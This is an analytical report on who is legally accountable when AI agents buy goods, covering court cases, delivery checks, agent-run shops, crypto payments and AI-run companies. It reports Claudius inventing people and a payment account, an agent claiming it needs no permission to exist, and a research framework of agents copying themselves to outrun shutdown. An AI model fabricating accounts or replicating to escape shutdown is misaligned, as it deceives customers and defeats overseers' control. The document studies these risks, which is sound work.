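In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada tried to avoid responsibility for what its chatbot told a customer. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, on another page of the same site, did not allow applications after travel. Before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected this and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

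Moffatt won his claim for negligent misrepresentation, so the tribunal did not hold that the chatbot had changed his contract. Its decisions also don't bind courts. But the same reasoning should apply to a buyer's agent. If the workshop's agent falsely assured a seller that the workshop had no unpaid debts, the workshop would struggle to avoid responsibility for the statement.

In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered trades that no human would knowingly have made. B2C2 used software to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017, an oversight by Quoine cut the exchange off from outside price data. The exchange then automatically closed some customers' positions by buying ether for them with bitcoin. B2C2's software was offering ether at 10 bitcoin each, a fallback price that its programmer had set for when market data ran short. The market price was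 about 0.04 bitcoin, so the customers paid roughly 250 times that. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

The court held by four to one that the trades were valid and that Quoine had broken its contract by reversing them. Quoine argued that its customers had traded by mistake and that B2C2 had known this. Since a program doesn't know anything, the majority considered what B2C2's programmer had known or believed, from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. They found he had not realised that anyone trading at this price would be making a mistake. Jonathan Mance dissented because he thought any reasonable trader who learned of the trades would have recognised a serious error at once, and that the law should release the customers from the trades.

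The majority relied on the programs being deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. AI agents built on language models can respond differently to the same request, and their developers can't foresee most of what the agents will buy. A programmer's beliefs from months earlier are therefore a poor guide to such a purchase, and the decision doesn't settle whose knowledge should count instead.

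*Amazon v. Perplexity* concerned shopping by an AI agent, but it was argued under hacking law. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, whose built-in agent can shop in a user's Amazon account. Amazon complained that the agent did this without identifying itself as AI and in breach of Amazon's terms. In March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney issued a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", according to Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*.

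On August 4, 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit vacated Amazon's injunction against Perplexity, becoming the first federal appeals court to rule on how the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to AI agents, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The act penalises "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges took this to mean a person, not a software tool. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that Perplexity's Assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site but don't communicate directly with Amazon's servers. The judges concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help. They rejected Amazon's claim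 under a similar California law for the same reasons, according to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) on Eric Goldman's blog.

This resembles UETA's approach, which also treats the person as the one acting and the software as a tool. But the judges' conclusion depended partly on the route that the messages took. If an agent ran on the AI company's servers and contacted Amazon from there, the company might be the one accessing Amazon's computers. There is no obvious reason for the route to matter in contract law, so the same purchase could be the user's act when Amazon wants payment and the AI company's act when Amazon alleges hacking.

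The ruling was also provisional, because the judges assessed only whether Amazon was likely to win. They left open claims based on contract or tort. FindLaw reports that on August 18 Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the appeal. Amazon had argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or product for a user. The judges found this evidence of harm weak and abstract, and they didn't have to decide whether a user must pay for something the Assistant bought by mistake.

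### Three versions of the pump order

If the agent follows its instructions and orders one suitable pump for $390, the workshop owes the price and the seller owes a pump. UETA, E-SIGN and the Model Law all support this result, even if the owner never saw the seller's website. The seller can't back out just because a program placed the order, nor can the owner back out just because she changed her mind, unless the seller's returns policy or a consumer law allows it. If an office manager at a larger firm had instructed the agent, ordinary agency law would determine whether the manager could commit the company, and the AI agent would merely be the manager's way of placing the order.

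Suppose the workshop needs four pumps but the agent orders 40, making a $1,600 purchase a $16,000 one. The order is still attributable to the workshop, so the owner needs a reason why it should not bind her. Section 10 of UETA covers errors but gives her little help. If she and the seller had agreed on a procedure for catching errors, such as a phone call before any large order, and only the seller failed to follow it, she could avoid an order that the call would have corrected. The section also sometimes lets an individual undo a mistake she makes while dealing with someone else's electronic agent. The individual must have had no chance to prevent or correct the error, and she must promptly notify the seller, take reasonable steps to return the goods and not have benefited from them.

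This right to undo a mistake covers only human error. The drafters classed an electronic agent's mistake as a system error. If no agreed procedure resolves it, they left the outcome to the parties' contract and the general law of mistake. They hoped that sellers would add confirmation screens, but these help little if the software that made the error also clicks "confirm".

American courts don't readily undo a contract because one side made a mistake. The owner would generally have to show that the mistake concerned a basic assumption, that it seriously hurt her, and that she had not taken the risk. She would also have to show that the seller had reason to know of the mistake, or caused it, or that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. The seller could reply that anyone who lets an agent shop unsupervised, knowing that agents make errors, takes the risk. Article 8 of the Model Law,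 which countries may leave out, similarly prevents the seller from relying on the order if the workshop could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew, or should have known, that the workshop didn't expect it.

The owner's chances of escaping the contract therefore depend heavily on what the seller could tell. If a two-person workshop that had bought one pump in five years suddenly ordered 40, a sales clerk would probably phone to check. If software accepted the order, the seller's staff might not notice. A court that followed the majority in *Quoine* would ask what the seller's programmer knew, and the programmer had probably never heard of the workshop. That approach makes a contract harder to escape when the seller has automated its sales. Mance's approach would be more favourable to the owner, because a reasonable person who saw the order would have had doubts.

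A signed mandate for no more than four pumps would help her more than the same limit in her chat history, provided the seller received the mandate. The seller could then have checked the order against the limit, so it would have a hard time denying that it had reason to know the order was too large.

Even if the contract stands, the workshop may not have to pay the full $16,000. If it refuses the extra pumps and the seller can resell them, the seller can usually claim only its lost profit or any shortfall in the price. The owner might then try to recover that amount from the company that supplied the agent. The Model Law doesn't affect such claims, according to UNCITRAL's guide, but the supplier's terms may exclude or limit them.

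The hardest case is when nobody can prove who deployed the agent. Suppose the workshop shares a building and an office computer with two other small firms. An agent on that computer orders a pump on credit, giving only the street address and a shared email address. All three owners deny having started it, and the logs don't record who did. To enforce the contract against one of them under UETA, the seller must prove that the order was that owner's act, and the usual standard of proof in a civil case is "more likely than not". If each owner is equally likely to be responsible, the chance for each is one in three, so the seller can't enforce the contract against any of them.

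E-SIGN doesn't help the seller, because the agent's action isn't legally attributable to anyone. The factors in UNCITRAL's guide might help, because they include who benefited from the action and don't require that person to have known what the system was doing. If only the workshop uses coolant pumps, and its old one had just failed, the order was probably for the workshop. If none of the firms needs a pump, there may be no buyer and so no contract. In that case, the seller could ask for the pump back but would have nobody to sue for the price.

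The problem gets worse when agents from several companies work together. Arbel and colleagues imagine a man in 2030 who lets an agent improve his home internet connection. It enlists copies of itself and agents from other companies, and three months later the FBI calls because his network has been using a defence contractor's network. The man approved the job, but an agent that nobody will claim approved the crucial step. If those agents had bought a new router, a court could probably attribute the purchase to him, since he had started the process and would benefit from it. A purchase unrelated to his request would be harder to attribute to him.

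### Laws against blaming the AI

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, someone sued over harm allegedly caused by an AI they developed, modified or used can't avoid liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If the workshop's agent damaged a seller's website while placing an order, the owner could not defend herself by saying that the agent had acted on its own. The company that built the agent could not use that defence either if the owner sued it.

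Article 10 of the Model Law similarly prevents a party that breaks a legal rule from escaping the consequences solely because it used an automated system, unless another law provides otherwise.

But AB 316 doesn't make anyone automatically liable. The plaintiff still has to prove the claim, including any negligence it requires, and the defendant can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or blame other people. The owner and the AI company could each blame the other, and the statute has no formula for dividing the loss between them. It also seems to be aimed more at claims for harm than at unpaid invoices, so it probably adds little to UETA in deciding whether the workshop must pay for 40 pumps. It doesn't help the seller whose pump went to the shared building, because a rule about defences helps only a seller who can identify the defendant.

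## Who receives the goods?

An AI agent can usually have a parcel delivered in its own name, because the buyer chooses the name on the label at checkout and the carrier relies mainly on the address. A seller can ship a pump to "Luna, Unit 4" as easily as to "Jane Smith, Unit 4". But the agent still needs an address it can use, and people to accept the parcel and use its contents.

Different people may control the delivery address, accept the parcel and use the goods. At a workshop, for example, the owner rents the building, an apprentice may take the parcel, and a mechanic fits the pump that was ordered. An investigator can use the address to find whoever controls the premises. The mechanic or his employer has the closest connection to the purchase because the pump was for them, but the carrier has no record of the mechanic. A driver can also leave the parcel on the step, in which case nobody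 accepts it in person.

### Which delivery points check identity

In the United States, carriers usually deliver ordinary parcels to homes and offices without checking anyone's identity. The driver may photograph the parcel on the step or take a signature without asking for identification. But for some goods, such as alcohol, an adult generally has to show identification.

Rented mailboxes have stricter rules. A commercial mail receiving agency accepts post for its customers and gives each one a numbered private mailbox at its street address. A customer must complete Form 1583, USPS's *Application for Delivery of Mail Through Agent*, in which "agent" means the mailbox company. The applicant needs a government-issued photo ID and a second document that confirms a home address, such as a lease or a vehicle registration. A driver's licence can serve as either, but not both. The applicant must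 also sign, or confirm the signature, in front of the mailbox company's staff or a notary, in person or on live video.

The mailbox company uploads the form to a Postal Service database and keeps a copy that postal inspectors can examine at any time. If the customer is a business, an officer has to sign and give a title. Anyone the customer authorises to collect the mail must provide the same two kinds of identification. If the mail will be forwarded, the customer also has to disclose the forwarding address, which lets an investigator follow the goods one step further. False statements can lead to fines or imprisonment. The Postal Service said in a January 2023 Federal Register notice that it would reject applications whose names and addresses didn't match the identity documents.

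The Postal Service rents out post office boxes itself, and its application for them, Form 1093, also requires identification. An AI agent could fill out either form, but it has no passport or lease to show.

Form 1583 covers only what the Postal Service delivers. PostScan Mail's *USPS Form 1583* explains that customers of this mailbox company don't need the form if they receive only deliveries from other carriers. The company verifies these customers' identities itself, outside the Postal Service's procedure.

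The mailbox check is stricter than the bank's in one respect, because a bank can open an account without seeing the customer. But Form 1583 doesn't require a company to identify its owners, and a mailbox company has no duty like a bank's to watch for suspicious activity.

The mailbox check is also much easier to avoid. Paying by card normally depends on an account at an institution that has checked somebody's identity, but a buyer who doesn't want to show identification for a mailbox can send the goods to a flat, an office or a friend's house. The check is a serious obstacle only for someone without access to an ordinary address, and an agent that works for a workshop can use the workshop's address.

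### Project Vend

*Project Vend* (Anthropic, 2025) shows how an AI agent gets physical goods when the people around it are happy to help. The AI company's model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. Andon Labs, which later opened the San Francisco store and the Stockholm café, built it with Anthropic.

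The instructions for the agent, nicknamed Claudius, included the line "You are the owner of a vending machine". They listed a name, an email address and a starting balance for the agent, along with the addresses of its storage and the machine. They also included the fact that Andon Labs' staff would restock or inspect the machine for an hourly fee. Claudius chose the products and prices, and used email to request labour and contact wholesalers.

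None of this made Claudius a legal owner, and parts of it were staged. The email tool couldn't send real emails, and Andon Labs secretly played the wholesaler. Claudius's orders therefore went to Andon Labs, whose employees also came to the office to stock the shelves. The machine was on Anthropic's premises, where a parcel for the shop was unlikely to confuse anyone.

Claudius found suppliers quickly, including two for a Dutch chocolate milk, but ran the shop poorly. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted them too, and Claudius bought many metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid, which caused the shop's steepest loss. Claudius also sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge where it was free. Customers paid through Venmo, an American payment app, but for a time Claudius told them to send money to an account it had made up.

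Claudius also invented people and places. It described a conversation about restocking with a Sarah at Andon Labs, who didn't exist, and said it had signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address in the cartoon. The next day it said it would deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic never established exactly what triggered this. An investigator with only Claudius's account would have searched for a person who didn't exist, so an agent's own records are weak evidence of who received something unless the carrier's or supplier's records match.

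In a December 2025 follow-up with the same title, Anthropic reported that newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, did better. Claudius could now use a web browser to compare suppliers and delivery times, and it could always see what its stock had cost. A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive, and a third, Clothius, designed and ordered merchandise. The business grew to two machines in San Francisco, one in New York and one in London.

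Weekly losses became rare, though the sums were small. In one message Seymour Cash, the chief executive, reported revenue of $2,649 against a quarterly target of $15,000. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent after Seymour Cash arrived, but it also tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic thought the business might have started making money despite it.

People still delivered the items and stacked the shelves, and an Anthropic employee in each of the other two cities kept the local fridge full. Anthropic withheld a payment interface so that Claudius had to check with a human before it bought anything, which makes these purchases unusually easy to attribute. When Claudius tried to hire a staff member as a security officer for $10 an hour, less than California's minimum wage, a colleague pointed out that it had no authority to employ anyone.

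The later shops gave agents more freedom to spend. At Andon Market, the San Francisco store, the agent Luna had a payment card, but the money still belonged to Andon Labs. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that Luna's staff greet customers and restock shelves. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* says Luna's mistakes included large, unnecessary orders.

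People who handle the goods can spot a bad order that the payment system let through, but usually only after the purchase. In the Stockholm café's first week, its agent, Mona, ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff objected, it suggested the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put its odder purchases on a shelf they named the "Hall of Shame", according to the Andon Labs post that Willison quotes.

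### Hiring strangers to collect and carry

An agent whose principal has no staff nearby can try to hire someone. Krook (2026) notes in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that an agent can do this through ordinary freelance sites such as Fiverr and Upwork if its user supplies a login or card details. In February 2026, the software engineer Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman, a marketplace built for agents to hire people. Agents can connect to it directly through software and post tasks, called bounties. Its home page includes "collect a package" among its suggested errands.

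The number of workers signed up to Rent-a-Human is a misleading measure of how much work there is. Within days of its launch, the site claimed more than 81,000 workers but only about 80 active agents, according to The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks*. It has since claimed more than 787,000 profiles.

*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) covers the 303 bounties publicly listed on February 20. The bounties offered 12,049 places for workers, many of them for social-media tasks that hundreds of people could do at once. The paper gives inconsistent totals for filled places, but all are below 3 per cent. Requesters had marked 37 bounties as completed, but 35 of those showed no places filled. One of the researchers applied for a task, followed an Instagram page as asked and sent a screenshot, but the requester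 never accepted the application or paid. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) describes a reporter who also earned nothing.

Agents also seem to post only a minority of the tasks. Mehta and Deshkumar traced 99 of the 303 bounties to software connections rather than the website. This doesn't prove that an AI agent chose to post them, because a person can use such a connection too. Some patterns do look automatic, such as one account that posted 20 bounties a median of 28 seconds apart.

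Little had changed by May 31. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 listings that advertised a task. RentAHuman had 778 of them, and its rivals Human Pages and GoHireHumans had one between them. Only 72 listings had a label naming an agent or bot as the requester, and these came from 20 displayed names. Three-quarters of the 72 required action in the physical world, compared with 45 per cent of listings with a human label. Nobody had verified the labels. Requesters had cancelled 404 of the 779 listings.

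Some of the tasks involved receiving goods. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* describes a February listing that asked for someone to collect a registered package from a post office. Landes's *Rent-a-Human* reports a $40 post office pickup, possibly the same one, that drew 30 applicants but remained incomplete. These listings show that agents or their users want people to collect parcels and that people are willing, but not that many parcels have been collected this way.

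### What the hired person knows

Staff at Andon Market can name their employer, but a worker on RentAHuman sees only a task, a price and a display name. In February, 300 of the 303 bounties described the requester as human, including every one that came through a software connection, so workers couldn't use the label to tell whether a requester was a person or an AI agent. One account that posted 20 bounties used three names, including "Claude".

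Workers often have to reveal more about themselves. YeckehZaare found requests for proof of the worker's identity in 31 per cent of the listings. If something goes wrong, the records may therefore make it easier to trace the worker who carried the box than whoever wanted it.

A carrier's criminal liability depends largely on what they knew. Under the innocent agent principle, someone who unknowingly carries out part of another person's crime generally isn't guilty, and the law treats the person who directed them as the offender. Krook points out that this can leave no one guilty when the director is an AI agent, which can't be guilty of a crime, and its user never intended one. He proposes holding users and hired workers strictly liable, meaning without proof of intent, for risks that are common knowledge. That would give workers a reason to refuse suspicious jobs, but it would help little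 when each job looks harmless. One worker could buy a drum of chemicals, another collect it and a third deliver it, without any of them knowing the whole plan. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, therefore argues that marketplaces need filters that check combinations of tasks. It treats liability for an agent's unlawful instructions as an open question.

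Suppose the workshop's agent pays for the pump with the company card and hires a stranger for $40 to fetch it from the seller's counter. The stranger is traceable if he showed identification or has a genuine profile on the marketplace. But the purchase isn't attributable to him, because he neither chose the pump nor allowed anyone to buy it. He is answerable for his own conduct, so a court could punish him if he stole the pump, but the seller can't make him pay the workshop's bill. If he refuses the next errand, the agent can hire another applicant. He is therefore not an accountable principal. His role would have been larger if he had lent his name and address for the order, as some people do when they receive equipment for a hidden principal.

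The answer changes if the hired person also does the buying. Krook quotes a RentAHuman listing, written in an agent's voice, for someone to buy a cold Pepsi and bring it to "my human David" outside a club in Barcelona. The sale would pass all three tests, as it would if an agent talked the mechanic into buying a pump, but the shop's records would contain nothing about David or his agent. This hardly matters for a Pepsi, but if the item were dangerous, an investigator would have to find the worker and ask who had wanted it, and the worker might know only a first name and where they met.

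## Can a crypto wallet or a company replace the human?

An AI agent that hires a stranger to fetch a pump needs money, but a bank will not accept the agent as a customer. A crypto wallet offers a way to pay without a bank. A company might replace the principal, because it is a legal person and could owe the price of the pump itself. People have tried both, and in May 2026 the developer of an agent named Manfred claimed that the agent had obtained a wallet, a company and an insured bank account.

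### Why a wallet needs no identity

A crypto wallet is a program that stores a private key, a long secret number, and uses it to approve payments from an address on a blockchain. A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers maintain together. To create a wallet, a program picks a random number as the key and calculates the matching address. This takes a fraction of a second, and nobody asks for a name or date of birth. To pay, the wallet signs an instruction with the key. The computers that run the blockchain check that the signature matches the address and that the address holds enough money, but they can't tell whether a person or a program produced the signature.

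In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) consider AI agents that could pay for their own upkeep. They expect these agents to rely on crypto wallets, because an agent without a human identity has great difficulty using ordinary banks. They add that, under the blockchain's own rules, nobody can disable a wallet.

That protection is weaker for USDC, the money that agents mostly use. USDC is a stablecoin, a crypto token meant to keep a fixed value, in this case one dollar. Circle, the company that issues USDC, can freeze the tokens at a given address. The agent would still have its key, but it couldn't spend the money.

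Having the key also doesn't make the agent the owner of the money. If the workshop's owner puts $50 in a wallet for her agent, the $50 remains hers, and she may well keep a copy of the key. If she bought the USDC on a regulated exchange, the exchange had to verify her identity, so an investigator could trace the agent's payment through the public ledger to the exchange and ask for her name. The trail is much harder to follow if she hid where the money came from, or if the agent earned it.

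Some agents with access to crypto don't have a wallet of their own. SiliconANGLE reports that Coinbase, an American exchange, lets an agent trade from an isolated portfolio or from the user's main account balance. The agent's access is another delegated credential, and the exchange knows whose account it is.

### How an x402 payment works

Coinbase also created x402, an open standard that lets software pay for something as part of an ordinary web request. It is named after the web status code 402, "Payment Required", which had long existed but was hardly used.

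Suppose the workshop's agent needs to extract the specifications of several pumps from suppliers' websites. Firecrawl sells this kind of web scraping for one cent per query, according to Levine's *The honest number behind AI agent payments*. The agent's software requests the data, and Firecrawl's server replies with code 402 and a price. The agent repeats the request and attaches a signed authorisation to pay one cent from its wallet. A facilitator, a service that settles the payment, checks the authorisation, submits the payment to the blockchain and pays the blockchain's transaction fee. The agent then gets the data.

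Firecrawl accepts cards too, but x402 lets a buyer try the service once without an account or a subscription. The seller needs to know only the buyer's blockchain address.

Anyone can look up a crypto payment on the public ledger, but the ledger doesn't record whose agent made it. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, notes that people can declare in a public registry that they own an agent's address. Registration is voluntary, most participants don't register, and nobody verifies the claims. No human has to approve the payment, so there is no natural point for a bank-style hold or confirmation to stop it. Controls that look for large payments miss one-cent purchases, and controls that count payments may flag almost every busy agent.

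### How much agents really spend

Published figures for x402 differ widely, partly because they count different things. Levine compares three figures for the same 30 days. Bloomberg reported $24 million in payments by AI agents, using data from x402.org, while the analytics company Allium found only about $3 million on the blockchain. An analyst at Artemis, another analytics company, then removed wash trades, in which wallets pay themselves or pass money in circles, and was left with $1.6 million. Levine does not explain the much larger gap between the first two figures.

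Copper's *Opening Bell* (2026) and Hodge cover longer periods. Both start with a total of about $52 million in nearly 200 million payments, although their periods begin in different months and Hodge also includes the Polygon blockchain.

| Source | Period | What the figure includes | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| x402.org, cited by Levine | 30 days | Reported total | $24 million |
| Allium, cited by Levine | Same 30 days | Payments found on the blockchain | About $3 million |
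| Artemis, cited by Levine | Same 30 days | Payments without wash trades | $1.6 million |
| Copper | October 2025 to July 2026 | All payments on the Base and Solana blockchains | $52 million |
| Copper | Same | Payments on Base that look genuine | About $29 million |
| Hodge | May 2025 to September 2026 | All payments through known facilitators | $52.7 million |
| Hodge | Same | Likely commerce | $25.6 million |
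| Hodge | Same | Likely commerce by agents | $0.15 million to $1.9 million |

Copper attributes 44 per cent of the total to November 2025, when wallets on Base were paying themselves. Hodge removes self-payments too, along with sellers with fewer than ten buyers and bulk flows from one or two payers. Both analyses discard roughly half of the money.

The remaining spending includes payments by simple scripts, which anyone can write to pay through x402 on a schedule. The blockchain records a script's payments and an AI agent's payments identically, so Hodge estimates the agents' share with two tests. The looser test counts payers whose payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size, on the theory that an agent tries different services while a script repeats one purchase. The stricter test also requires that the pattern lasted for months and that the payer registered as an agent or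 paid more than one seller. Agents account for 7.5 per cent of the likely commerce under the looser test and 0.6 per cent under the stricter one.

Both tests could be wrong by a lot. Hodge acknowledges that an agent that always uses the same one-cent service looks like a script. An agent that spent its whole wallet on a $400 pump would also fail, because its average payment would be too large. The tests are better suited to estimating small data purchases than to finding machinery purchases.

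Most purchases that agents make through x402 do seem to be small. Levine lists web scraping, browser sessions, image generation, and a service that sells business contacts and map data to sales teams' agents for pennies per request. In late 2025, according to Hodge, much of the money went into speculation that looked like the creation of meme tokens, which are crypto tokens based on jokes. By mid-2026, AI services made up more of the spending. None of these purchases needs a delivery address. Copper found that the ten applications featured on an x402 tracking site took in $444,000 across 24.8 million payments, an average of less than two cents each.

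The people publishing these figures have commercial interests in the subject. Levine is a partner at a16z crypto, which invests in crypto companies, and Copper sells services to investors in digital assets. Both still argue that the popular figures are far too high, which makes their lower estimates more credible. Hodge writes for TRM Labs, which sells blockchain-monitoring tools and would benefit if companies worried more about tracing agents' payments. He ends his post by calling for "agentic compliance", but he also finds that agents account for very little of the money.

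### Agents that pay for themselves

A wallet matters more for accountability if no human has to refill it. Qu and colleagues call an agent self-sovereign if it can keep itself running without continuing human involvement, and they describe four levels leading to self-sovereignty.

At Level 1, a human sponsor supplies the agent's accounts, computing power and means of payment. The workshop's agent is at this level. Its owner can stop it by cancelling its credentials or shutting down the program.

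At Level 2, the agent controls its own funds and expects to earn at least as much as it spends. Qu and colleagues write this condition as:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

Here E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over a period such as a week. The costs on the right are for running the AI model, using outside tools, renting servers, paying transaction fees, and repeating failed work. Qu and colleagues mention one agent whose creator said it earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. They also cite an AI company's claim that its model costs about a dollar an hour to run. Running this model around the clock would cost an agent $168 a week, so $200 in revenue would leave $32 for the other costs.

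But even a profitable Level 2 agent still depends on a particular server or an account that requires identification, which Qu and colleagues call a choke point. The server's owner or the account's provider can shut the agent down no matter how much money is in its wallet. Freelance sites and publishing platforms, where an agent might earn money, may also require identification or ban automated accounts, so it can face identity checks before it has any income.

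At Level 3, the agent gets around the choke point by renting new servers and starting copies of itself on them. This works if it can start copies faster than people can shut them down. A Level 4 agent can also change its own methods and code when a platform blocks it or it loses a source of income. Qu and colleagues argue that the components of such an agent already exist, including AI services and cloud providers that accept crypto.

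They regard self-sovereign agents as a near-term possibility, but concede that most tests of agents' earning power use isolated tasks, which are weak evidence of whether an agent could run a business for months. Existing agents with wallets mostly depend on issuing meme coins. Hodge's figures also show little sign of a self-supporting population. He estimates that agents spend roughly $5,000 to $11,000 a month through x402. If an agent costs a dollar an hour to run, that would keep only about 7 to 15 agents running continuously. The comparison is rough, because agents can pay for their computing power in other ways.

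Developers may not want to let go of a profitable agent. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements for an agent that copies itself: every copy keeps its own money, all the copies share one wallet with the developer, or each copy pays the developer part of its surplus. They expect the last two to appear first because the developer profits from them. Under either of those, an investigator could follow the profits to a human even if the agent no longer takes instructions from anyone. That may not be possible if every copy keeps its own money.

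### Buying a pump with a wallet

Suppose the workshop's agent has $500 in USDC and is trying to buy the $400 pump. It can pay directly only if the seller accepts USDC. If the seller accepts only cards and bank transfers, the agent needs a business that exchanges crypto for a gift card or prepaid card, or a person who will take the crypto and buy the pump. The business may ask for identification, and the person would have to use their own name and payment card.

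A seller that does accept USDC gets its money before shipping the pump, and no card issuer can later reverse the payment, so it has less reason to ask who the buyer is. The workshop loses some protection, because its owner can't ask an issuer to withhold payment if the wrong pump arrives. Copper expects payments between machines to remain small until the networks offer a way to reverse payments and extend credit. Credit would bring back the identity problem, since a seller that ships first needs to know who will pay.

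The agent still needs someone to receive and fit the pump, so the delivery address still leads to the workshop. But the payment no longer leads to a bank's verified record of the owner's identity, which was the most reliable record behind the original order. The seller's file contains only the name and address that the agent typed in. This makes little difference for an honest workshop, but someone who wants to hide could combine a wallet with a false name and a borrowed address, and an investigator would have no bank that could identify them.

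The wallet also doesn't make the agent a legal buyer, so the contract is still with the workshop. For the agent to buy without a human principal, some other legal person would have to own the money and make the contract.

### A company with no members

In 2014 Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, proposed a way to create such a legal person without changing the law. His proposal uses a limited liability company, or LLC, whose owners are called members and generally don't have to pay its debts. Its operating agreement, a contract that sets the company's internal rules, can say almost anything. Bayern's method has four steps:

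1. A human forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement for the company.
3. The agreement says that the company will act as a particular AI system decides.
4. She leaves the company, so it has no members.

If an AI system ran a company and no human were left to overrule it, the system would still not be a legal person, but the company would be. The company could own USDC, order a pump and owe the seller the price. The seller could sue the company, but could collect only what the company had.

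Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, turned the idea into a warning in 2018. He argued that an algorithm could control most kinds of company in most countries and do business under the company's identity without revealing what it was. He expected such companies to do best at crime, where having no human to punish is an advantage. Governments would struggle to stop them because they often don't know who controls the companies they register. A company can also move its registration to another jurisdiction, and jurisdictions compete for the fees.

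The lawyer Matthew Scherer objected in 2018 that courts would not accept the loophole Bayern and LoPucki had found. Legislatures wrote these statutes for businesses that people own, and he thought it implausible that they had, without saying so, created independent legal persons run by software.

Under the uniform act that many states have adopted in some form, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Delaware's act also dissolves an LLC with no members, unless someone, such as the representative of a member who has died, joins in time. The delay is obviously meant to let a business survive its owner's death, which fits Scherer's reading better than Bayern's.

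The uniform act lets an operating agreement change many of its default rules, and Bayern argued that the 90-day rule was one of them. He also suggested using two LLCs, each the only member of the other, so that neither would lack a member. A court might regard this as an obvious trick, but someone would first have to bring a case, and state officials don't normally check how many members a company has. A memberless company that paid its bills and annual fees could probably continue for years after it should legally have dissolved.

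Delaware officials have proposed openly allowing AI-run companies, provided each has a member. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*, describe an "artificial intelligence company" whose daily business an AI agent would manage. It could own property, take on debts and go to court in its own name. John Nay runs Norm Ai, the company leading the project with the state, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's secretary of state. In 2023, Nay argued that the law of several states didn't clearly prevent an AI agent from running a company without a human in charge. He and Patibanda-Sanchez now think that a ban would fail and that such businesses will move offshore unless the United States gives them a legal home.

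An AIC would have a single member, which would have to provide enough capital. Beyond that, the member would not be liable for the company's debts unless it used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law. The company would have to keep a log of its activities and tell everyone it deals with that it is part of a test. A committee of officials and outside experts would decide which companies to admit, officials could suspend them, and the programme would end after 30 months. *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) likewise describes the programme as a supervised sandbox, a limited trial under special rules.

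If an AIC ordered the workshop's pump, the seller would know which company owed the money and that it had some capital, which would be an improvement on an anonymous wallet. But the AIC's member can be another company, so the seller might have to look through several layers of companies to find a human. If the AIC ordered 40 pumps by mistake and ran out of money, the seller could not normally collect the rest of what it was owed from a member that had met the capital requirement.

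### What Manfred did

On May 1, 2026, ClawBank, a project that builds financial tools for AI agents, announced that an agent had formed its own company. ClawBank said the agent, which called itself Manfred Macx after a character in the novel *Accelerando*, had a crypto wallet, a federally insured bank account and an Employer Identification Number, the tax number the US Internal Revenue Service gives to businesses. TodayOnChain's *AI agent forms its own company, gets ready to trade crypto*, a summary of a report by the crypto news site CoinDesk, repeats these claims. Griffin (2026), in *ClawBank AI Manfred forms its own US corporation and gets bank account*, reports that ClawBank's developer, Justice Conder, said that to the company's knowledge no AI agent had previously "initiated and completed the legal formation of its own corporation".

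Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* reports that Manfred's account on X posted, "I do not need permission to exist."

A company's tax number, or EIN, is poor evidence that the company can replace the human. According to the IRS's *Responsible parties and nominees*, an application for an EIN must name a responsible party, meaning someone who owns or effectively controls the business and manages its money. Except for government bodies, this must be a person, not a company or other entity. It also can't be a nominee, who has only limited authority while a company is being formed and little or no control over its assets. When the IRS tightened the process, it explained that a company can't use its own EIN to get another one, and that the person named normally needs a Social Security number or an individual taxpayer number. Under IRS guidance to its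 staff, a foreigner who can't get either number may write "foreign" or "N/A" in the box, but the application must still name a person.

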